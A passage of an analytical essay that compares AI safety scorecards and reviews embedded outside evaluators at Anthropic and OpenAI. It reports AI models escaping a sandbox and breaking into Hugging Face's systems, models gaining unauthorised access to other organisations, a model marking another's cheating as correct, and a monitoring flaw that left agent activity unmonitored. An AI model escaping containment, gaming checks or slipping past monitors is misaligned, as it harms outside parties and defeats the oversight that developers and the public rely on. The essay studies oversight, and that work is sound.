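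Rounding scores to letter grades can make a small change look large. In December 2025 OpenAI scored 2.31, which earned a C+. By July 2026 its score had fallen by only 0.03, but its grade had dropped a step. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. Z.ai finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, but averaging the letter grades in the table puts Alibaba Cloud ahead, 0.68 to 0.57, so the two are best treated as tied.

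How much each domain should count is a matter of judgement. Each makes up a sixth of the total, so a company can make up for a poor grade in Existential Safety with a good one in Information Sharing. A reader who thinks human survival matters more than the other subjects could count Existential Safety twice, which would lower Anthropic's average from 2.55 to 2.37 and OpenAI's from 2.10 to 1.99. Dropping the domain as too speculative to grade would instead raise the averages to 2.80 and 2.26. Anthropic stays ahead in both cases, but the two companies tie at D+ in Existential Safety, so these grades give a reader who cares only about existential risk no reason to prefer Anthropic.

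The domains also contain different numbers of indicators. An indicator in Existential Safety counts for about 4% of the overall grade on average, while one in Information Sharing counts for less than 2%.

Comparing scores across editions is harder than comparing companies within one edition. Anthropic's overall score barely moved, from 2.64 in July 2025 to 2.67 in December and 2.66 in July 2026, while DeepSeek's rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47. DeepSeek is unlikely to have nearly tripled its safety efforts in five months and then halved them, so changes in the panel, the indicators and the evidence probably explain some of that movement.

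An average can also hide the change that matters most to some reviewers. Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C to C+ to B- over the three editions, even though the company had dropped its unilateral pause commitments before the third. One reviewer wrote that dropping them had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Others evidently gave more weight to the new framework's detail and its provision for outside review.

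### What the Index leaves out

The most serious limit of the Index is that the institute cannot check what companies tell it. The institute says it "must assume official reports are truthful" and calls this a significant limitation given the stakes. A company that exaggerated its testing in a system card would probably get a better grade than one that had published nothing.

The Index leaves out some important subjects because companies say so little about them, such as how much they spend on protecting their models from theft. It may also undervalue a good safety culture, which is hard to document. In Current Harms, the institute treats benchmark results as a minimum standard, since a model can pass the benchmarks and still contribute to a user's suicide or a military disaster. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business customers that the scores do not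 certify how safely a particular model will perform in use.

Five of the ten indicators in Information Sharing concern whether a company has joined a voluntary scheme, endorsed a statement or answered the institute's own survey. A company that ignores the survey loses credit and also misses a chance to supply evidence for other domains. Another of the five is whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could reasonably reject that policy and still test its models well.

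Mistral, which came last, objects that the method penalises open-weight developers. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can build in the safety controls they need. It also said that open models are a check on a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else. Mistral is right about some of the indicators. One covers protection against fine-tuning, the further training that can remove a model's safeguards. A developer can do little to prevent this once anyone can download the model.

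But that is one indicator out of 37, and openness cannot explain most of Mistral's grades. Alibaba Cloud also releases open models, and it got a C- in Current Harms, while Mistral got an F. An open-weight developer can publish a safety framework as easily as anyone else. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Mistral promised to publish one, but it had not done so when the institute collected its evidence.

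### Written promises and evidence of action

The Index combines policies, test results, incidents and opinions in one grade. Other researchers have measured less and explained each score more fully. Stelling and colleagues rated only what twelve companies write in their safety frameworks, using 65 criteria adapted from the practices of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the framework states the maximum risk the company will accept, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

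The researchers scored each criterion from 0 to 100%. A bare mention earned 10%, a structured approach with important gaps 50%, and an excellent and comprehensive one 90%. A firm "we will" earned more than "we may consider". They weighted the criteria by importance within four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They also published the reasoning behind all 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks, which is more precise than anything the Index offers. A company that disputes its result can see exactly which sentence lowered its score.

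Stelling and colleagues put Anthropic first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, was third with 24%. Meta got 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding benchmark from industries that have had decades to improve. But the benchmark doesn't explain all of the shortfall. The researchers calculated that a company could reach 54%, three times the median, by adopting the best provision that any of the twelve had already written for each criterion.

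None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and all scored below 25% for defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk they would accept.

Anthropic's one-point lead depends on the weights. It scored 49% on governance to OpenAI's 35%, and slightly higher on treating risks, but OpenAI scored higher on identifying and analysing them. If governance counted half as much as the other dimensions, OpenAI would lead 33.0% to 32.1%. The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, from May 2025, so the 34% does not apply to version 3. SaferAI last updated its public ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

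A high score for a framework does not show that the framework is good or that the company follows it. Stelling and colleagues note that a company could score well for having a danger threshold even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would fall below it.

Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that sixteen companies had kept the eight voluntary commitments they made to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024. These included attacking their own models in search of flaws, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched only the companies' own publications for evidence of action up to 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed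 the rest.

OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), Anthropic 24 (80%), Google 23 (76.7%) and Microsoft 22 (73.3%). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, satisfied four. The average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was about 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. Still, at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three indicators for weight security, so others could probably say more without making theft easier.

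Some of the points in the White House study were very easy to get. Every company satisfied the indicator for joining a forum on information sharing, because all sixteen belonged to the same government consortium. Four indicators concerned marking audio and images as AI-generated. Eight companies made no models that produce either, but still got all four points, which equals Apple's entire score. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

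This makes it difficult to apply one standard to every company. The commitments applied equally to companies that train frontier models and to companies that mostly use other people's. Wang and colleagues conclude that some of the commitments were inappropriate for some signatories, and that future ones should be tailored to a company's place in the industry. Their advice is sensible, but tailored standards make companies harder to compare. The Index partly avoids this problem by grading only large developers of general-purpose models, because these companies are similar enough for most of its questions to apply to all of them.

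### How far the scorecards agree

The scorecards agree on the broad order of the leading American companies, but not on every place.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, 65 criteria | White House commitments, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 76.7% (Google) |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 66.7% |
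| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | did not sign |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places each time, but OpenAI leads on the White House commitments by only one indicator. That lead is weak evidence of a real difference, because the two scorers often disagreed at first.

The scorecards disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta. The Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead, and so does AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that tracks what companies do to prevent catastrophes. Its last update, in September 2025, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. But Meta is one point ahead in the study of frameworks. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's document describes in more detail how a catastrophe might happen and how the company would monitor a released model, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two scorecards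 also count research and system cards, where Google DeepMind does better. Both results can be right, because Google DeepMind can do more for safety than Meta while promising less in its framework.

The scorecards' agreement about the top of the ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not independent. For its Safety Frameworks domain, the Index uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, although the Index's own reviewers decide the grades. For Existential Safety, it uses AI Lab Watch's record of published research. All the scorers also read the same company documents. If Anthropic's system cards made its testing look better than it was, several scorecards would probably contain the same error.

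### Whether openness passes for safety

Outsiders can grade only what they can see, so a company that publishes more gives them more to reward. The Foundation Model Transparency Index can help show how far openness and safety differ, because its 100 indicators measure only openness. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored thirteen companies.

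IBM came first with 95, the highest score in the index's history. Writer and AI21 Labs, which also sell mainly to businesses, were next. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36. Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each and were in the bottom group with Mistral. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their training data, the risks of their models or what they did to reduce those risks.

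IBM's record shows why a transparency score should not be treated as a measure of safety. In the White House study, which covered an earlier period, IBM satisfied only 53% of the indicators and got nothing for protecting model weights. DeepSeek was in the middle group for transparency but failed the AI Safety Index. Transparency scoring gives credit for disclosing a policy, whether or not the policy is good. For example, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic a point for disclosing the name of its web crawler, the program that collects pages for training, and how the crawler treats websites that opt out.

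Part of the drop to an average of 40 in the latest edition may come from changes to the test, because the researchers had rewritten many of the indicators since 2024. But some companies did stop publishing information they had previously disclosed. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported how much computing power and energy its training used and how much carbon it emitted, but it did not do so in 2025, even though its score was still among the highest.

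Defenders of scorecards can say that they reward disclosure deliberately, because the public can't rely on safety work that a company keeps secret, and rivals can't learn from it. Stelling and colleagues make this case for frameworks. They chose practices that they believe companies should document publicly, and they argue that a framework describing inadequate risk management should score low, whatever the company does in private. This argument is persuasive for promises about when a company will stop or whom it will warn, but less so for security, where secrecy can be a protection.

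Openness can also lower a company's score. The Index now has an indicator for major incidents, and reviewers can mark a company down only for incidents they know about. A company that discloses its accidents can therefore look worse than one with few users, little press coverage and no disclosures. Reviewers had a similar problem when grading DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral on Governance and Accountability. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. Disclosure thus helps a company in some parts of a scorecard and hurts it in others, and a reader cannot easily tell from a single grade which effect is larger.

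### Writing to the test

Companies can learn from published criteria what to improve, but also what to say. The Future of Life Institute encourages companies to use its criteria, and its website lists ways for each one to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of the advice would require real changes, such as removing the power of OpenAI's leaders to override their safety advisers. Publishing a whistleblowing policy is easier. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company in the Index to have published one, and a year later Anthropic had too.

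When a scorecard's goal is disclosure, companies that disclose more to raise their scores can be doing what the scorers want. For the 2024 edition of the transparency index, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports and worked more closely with the scorers did considerably better in 2025, so the score partly measures effort. Effort does not fully explain the results, since Anthropic disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI did and more without submitting a report, leaving the researchers to compile one.

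Promises are harder to judge, because firm ones are easy to write. In the study of frameworks, companies outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as frontier developers got the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42 got 90% for its risk committee, and the South Korean company Naver, which scored only 10% overall, got 90% for board oversight. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could learn from these companies. They also suggest that a company far from the frontier can promise more because it faces less pressure to carry out its promises.

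California's SB 53 adds a penalty for breaking some of these promises. A large developer can now be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fine is small for companies of this size, but it gives them a reason to promise only what they intend to do. It may also lead their lawyers to write "may" instead of "will", which would lower the companies' scores.

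xAI made that kind of change in August 2025, before the law took effect. The draft of its framework from February said that the company "would" take various steps, and the final version mostly said that it "may". The earlier promise to have outsiders attack its safeguards was gone. The researchers caught these changes and lowered the scores, which is what a fixed list of criteria is good for.

If a benchmark's questions are also in a model's training data, the model can score well by memorization. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests it reports. This weakens any scorecard that relies on benchmark results, including the Current Harms domain of the AI Safety Index.

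Companies seem to care about the grades. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the Index is "already having an impact in internal discussions", and noted that more than half of the companies answered the survey after showing little interest at first. But Tegmark is not a neutral judge of the Index, and xAI's withdrawal is evidence against his claim. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ended up in the middle of the transparency index, and Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies try to avoid an especially low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

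A company can raise its score by improving its written commitments without becoming safer. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing its test results. Stelling and colleagues cite this as an example of why a score for written commitments may overrate a company. Such a score may also underrate a company that does careful work but documents little of it, and the researchers conclude that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits.

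## The view that only independently checked claims count

The Future of Life Institute has to take companies at their word because its reviewers have no inside access. Auditors would give a company no credit for a safety claim until an outsider has tried to disprove it, with enough access to succeed if the claim is false. On this view, a responsible company gives outsiders that access, answers their questions and lets them publish their findings. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised this in September 2026, but their companies have since agreed to rather different terms.

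### What documents and finished models leave out

A company can be right about a risk without having shown that it is right. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a survey of how staff used the model, and METR objected to its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. A scorer would have been very unlikely to find the miscounted answer, and might well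 have given Anthropic credit for publishing the survey.

Outside testing has usually come too late to fill this gap. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain that most outside evaluators have worked remotely, sending tasks to a model before its release. These evaluators see how the model responds, but not what it has been doing inside the company or who was watching it.

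In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues against relying on such tests. They often come after internal deployment has begun, when a misaligned model could already have done its worst damage. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and on how staff respond to alarms, and a tester with access only to the model can't examine either. Models can also often tell when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary work.

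Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine training runs as well as finished models. They would look at the tasks and rewards, copies of the model saved during training (checkpoints), and what the company did when something looked wrong. Someone with this access might have noticed that, with the hospital data, one of OpenAI's models was marking another's cheating as correct.

### The Hugging Face incident

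In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally got out of their sandbox and broke into the systems that run Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring failed to prevent this. Apollo Research argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

Evaluators came in only afterwards, when staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August investigating how the models had behaved. They asked how OpenAI had compiled the data it gave them and requested a fuller set of transcripts. But Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluators could not question the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly. The small team also had far too much material to read, so it handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The team's technical contact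 at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers the company later dismissed, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* by Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

On September 15, members of the House science committee met representatives of OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR and Anthropic for a briefing on incidents in which AI had escaped control. On September 30, METR published written testimony to the Senate from its president, Chris Painter. An independent account existed by then, but it relied largely on records that OpenAI had supplied. Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

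Other companies besides OpenAI had this problem. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and that the company had not noticed at first. In August a similar case involving a Meta model came to light.

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators working inside a company could find such weaknesses before a model does. The best evidence is what METR has found on short visits. A METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March and found that changing a single setting could make the monitoring system misclassify internal agents' activity, so that much of it would probably go unmonitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking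 OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI had a strong reason to find them itself, since it said the July incident had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Two people found flaws in three weeks at a company that had just had a very public failure of the same kind, which suggests that developers struggle to find all of these flaws by themselves. However, finding flaws does not necessarily prevent accidents, and nobody can say whether an evaluator at OpenAI in June would have looked in the right place.

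### How an embedded assessment runs

An audit needs something definite to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators take a safety claim made by the developer and try to verify or falsify it. Apollo is mainly concerned with scheming, meaning that a model covertly works against its developers. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

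- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' control.
- Strong tests have found no tendency to do so.
- The model has never attempted it during internal deployment.
- Monitoring would detect reasoning about it.

Suppose a company claims that its models have never attempted subversion during internal deployment. Before evaluators can test this, the two sides have to settle the seven questions that Charnock and colleagues set out:

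1. What can the evaluators examine? For this claim, they would need to see the monitoring system, the restrictions on internal agents, and the evidence that the model is aligned.
2. How do they gather information? They might run tests on internal systems, read agents' logs and incident reports, and interview staff.
3. How long do they stay? They could come for a fixed period, stay until they have finished, or work there continuously.
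4. When do they come? The company could choose the date, or visits could be regular, follow an accident or be unannounced.
5. What terms protect each side? These cover access, security, the evaluators' independence and legal liability.
6. What do they publish? The options run from nothing at all to a detailed report.
7. Whom do they tell about a serious problem? This could be a senior employee, the board or a government body.

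The evaluators would then look for evidence against the claim. If the company's logs contain no alarms, that could mean no model misbehaved or the monitor missed the misbehavior. To find out how much the monitor misses, they could stage harmless imitations of an attempt and count how many it catches. If it catches 60%, a real attempt would have about a 40% chance of raising no alarm, and perhaps more if the model chose a time when it was less likely to be caught. The evaluators would also check whether anyone reads the alarms and whether the monitor covers all the agents that matter, since a clean record is no evidence about agents it doesn't cover.

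Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work, and they want the company to give a specific reason for any refusal. They recommend continuous assessment because a company keeps changing its models and tools, so earlier results may no longer hold. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could see it first and remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but not merely embarrassing findings. If the removals mattered to the conclusions, the evaluators would say so. The company would then publish a plan for carrying out the recommendations it accepts.

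Evaluators would take serious or unresolved concerns to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This works only if those bodies want to hear them. When Anthropic published its August risk report, the trust had the power to request an outside review of the report but had not done so, as Mowshowitz pointed out at the time.

### The contracts at Anthropic and OpenAI

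Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees were working in its offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face about evaluation work.

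OpenAI's programme followed a month later. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is investigating whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether the company would notice. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), with access to checkpoints and monitoring records. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.

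Goodfire studies how models work internally and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a consultant who helps a company fix its training does a different job from an auditor who tells the public whether the company succeeded.

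The three contracts with the most detailed public terms compare as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | Subject to OpenAI's approval |
| Duration | Since October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
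| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in agreed categories, and decides what falls within those categories | OpenAI can request them for confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for any non-public information |
| Disclosing limits | METR can say whether redactions affected its findings | Apollo can explain how limits affected its conclusions | Transluce can publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused |

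Anthropic's terms give access closer to an employee's. OpenAI has brought in more organisations, and their published terms show outsiders quite precisely where the limits are. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". OpenAI decides whether Transluce can see more.

One restriction on Transluce conflicts with the case for embedding. Its staff can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish results about such models. So the public will learn about released models, which outsiders could already test to some extent, but not about the internal ones that broke into Hugging Face. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so someone other than OpenAI's managers will read them. It also expects a broader assessment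 in early 2027, though it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

Critics have focused on conversations with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under these rules, an employee who thinks managers are hiding a problem would have good reason not to come forward.

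OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may be true, but Altman's pledge went further. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to set it up, but concludes that it does not meet the pledge.

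OpenAI says the programme fulfils its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the agreement with the US government that also covers outside assessment. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but because the company did not mention Altman's September pledge, he thinks it may be retreating to the weaker of its two promises.

Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote in early December that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the programme's work to be "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching any definitive finding.

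Outsiders cannot yet tell whose description is right. They know about the dispute only because Apollo insisted on being free to explain the limits of its work, a freedom that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Because Apollo has used that freedom, readers already know that if it finds nothing wrong in one part of one model's training, they should not treat the result as a verdict on OpenAI's models in general.

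Other companies have offered less. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot study of the danger from AI agents working inside AI companies. All four let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review unpublished evidence about their safeguards. METR explained that the companies could decide which unpublished evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control over the report. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for embedded assessments, according to Charnock and colleagues. Such support is easy to express, and an auditor would give a company no credit for it until the company had signed a contract and given an assessor access.

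### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's most important assessment so far was already under way when Anthropic announced the October arrangement. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

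METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was far from certain, and would not have been surprised if they were improving 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

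Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, meaning that a year's work would produce between about 13 months and nearly three years of progress at the old rate. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

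METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Lorica cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may apply less to messier work.

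Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace of progress had otherwise stayed the same. The scores of unreleased models rule this out, so an outsider with only public data could have used a sound method and still reached the wrong conclusion.

METR could also compare two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had considerably sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was plausible "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR used figures from the private version to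 calculate an acceleration of 1.97 based on one of the company's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence may have been true, since 1.97 is less than two, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was about it. These omissions mattered because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for accelerated research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the acceleration study alongside Anthropic's framework, went further and wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

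Anthropic, however, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz points out that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

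Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. A detailed account of how a company made its research twice as fast would be very useful to its rivals, and publishing it could make the race more dangerous. Publication would also cost Anthropic money, and readers cannot tell which concern led to any particular redaction. They now have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. This is still an improvement, because METR was willing to criticise the company in public and because readers know how much they are missing. But nobody can verify METR's judgement if it alone can check the evidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask to see the full version and subpoena the company if necessary.

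### Secrecy, scarce experts and the power to end access

Companies have good reason to worry about their secrets. An evaluator who works in the building may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to the assessment, and will still know how the engineers solve problems after leaving. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can supervise evaluators, log what they do and make them wait before joining a competitor. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States already have to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. With strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to go straight to a rival.

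This is persuasive about leaks, but the restrictions have a drawback. Charnock and colleagues also suggest keeping evaluators physically apart from unrelated work, which would prevent some of the chance discoveries that make it worth having evaluators in the building. Von Arx values conversations with employees for the same reason: "They tell you what you're missing."

Attackers can also target a company's models through its evaluators. In August METR disclosed that someone had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year, and that attackers had later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A company could reasonably hesitate to send its most valuable models to a small non-profit. However, this is a better argument against remote testing than against embedding evaluators in the company, because remote evaluators often need credentials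 that work over the internet, while embedded ones can use the company's devices in its offices.

The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. Since September, METR has completed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, two reviews of the August risk report, the acceleration study and the test of OpenAI's monitoring. It now has six people at Anthropic and plans further work at OpenAI. If it misunderstands how these companies operate, few others are in a position to notice. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators need expertise suited to the systems they assess, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare.

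Charnock and colleagues expect growing demand to attract more evaluators, and think standard contracts would save time. Raising money may be easier than training people. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but training will take longer because the people who know a frontier lab's systems best already work there. Until more evaluators are trained, they probably can't continuously assess every large developer, and checking fewer claims thoroughly would be more useful than skimming many.

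The most serious weakness is that a company can end the arrangement. An evaluator who expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it, even if the company makes no threat. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control, but they also mention that contracts could let a company withdraw before publication. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let that company block only the unfavorable reports, and the public would not know how many it had blocked.

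Publicity gives evaluators some protection. Apollo and Transluce can tell the public when OpenAI refuses them something, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse, and a company that dismissed its evaluators mid-assessment would have to explain why. But this works only on companies that have given evaluators access. Charnock and colleagues warn that voluntary assessments can expose well-intentioned companies to embarrassment and legal trouble while shielding those that never take part.

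Bank examiners do not have this problem, because they work under a law and a bank cannot ask them to leave. AI law has moved a little in this direction. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its safety framework rules, and the European Union's code of practice asks signatories to use independent evaluators. As Charnock and colleagues describe them, neither provision puts evaluators inside a company with an employee's access. Anthropic plans to propose, by 15 December, ways governments could fund such evaluators, secure their access and protect their independence.

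## The view that joining the race is itself irresponsible

Stronger protections for evaluators would make a company's safety claims easier to believe, but would do little to satisfy critics who think the company should not be doing the research at all. These critics can accept that the company tests its models thoroughly and keeps its promises, and still object that it is trying to build something its own leaders say could escape human control or kill a great many people.

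### Why being the safest competitor is not enough

Soares observes that leaders of AI companies regularly acknowledge a sizeable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity. They build the technology anyway, on the grounds that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, rejects that excuse from any company. In *Anthropic delenda est* (Latin for "Anthropic must be destroyed"), she argues that a developer of superintelligence would first need scientific consensus that it is safe and the consent of the public, neither of which anyone has obtained.

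If a company needs consent from the people its AI puts at risk, then whether it is safer than its rivals is irrelevant. Even the most skilled surgeon is not allowed to operate on a patient who has refused. But people impose small risks on strangers without asking, for example by driving, so the argument from consent is much stronger if the risk from AI is large.

Other critics care mainly about results, so their judgment depends on how much an extra competitor speeds up the race. Suppose a careless company would build superintelligence with a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a careful one with a 10% chance. If the careful company joins and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls to 15%. But its arrival also leaves everyone less time for safety work. If that raises both risks by half, to 30% and 15%, the overall risk is 22.5%, and the careful company should have stayed out. In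 this example, joining reduces the overall risk only if it raises both risks by less than a third. Nobody knows the real figures, so people who agree that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals can still disagree about whether it should exist. Zarkesh left Anthropic partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with it.

### The November statement

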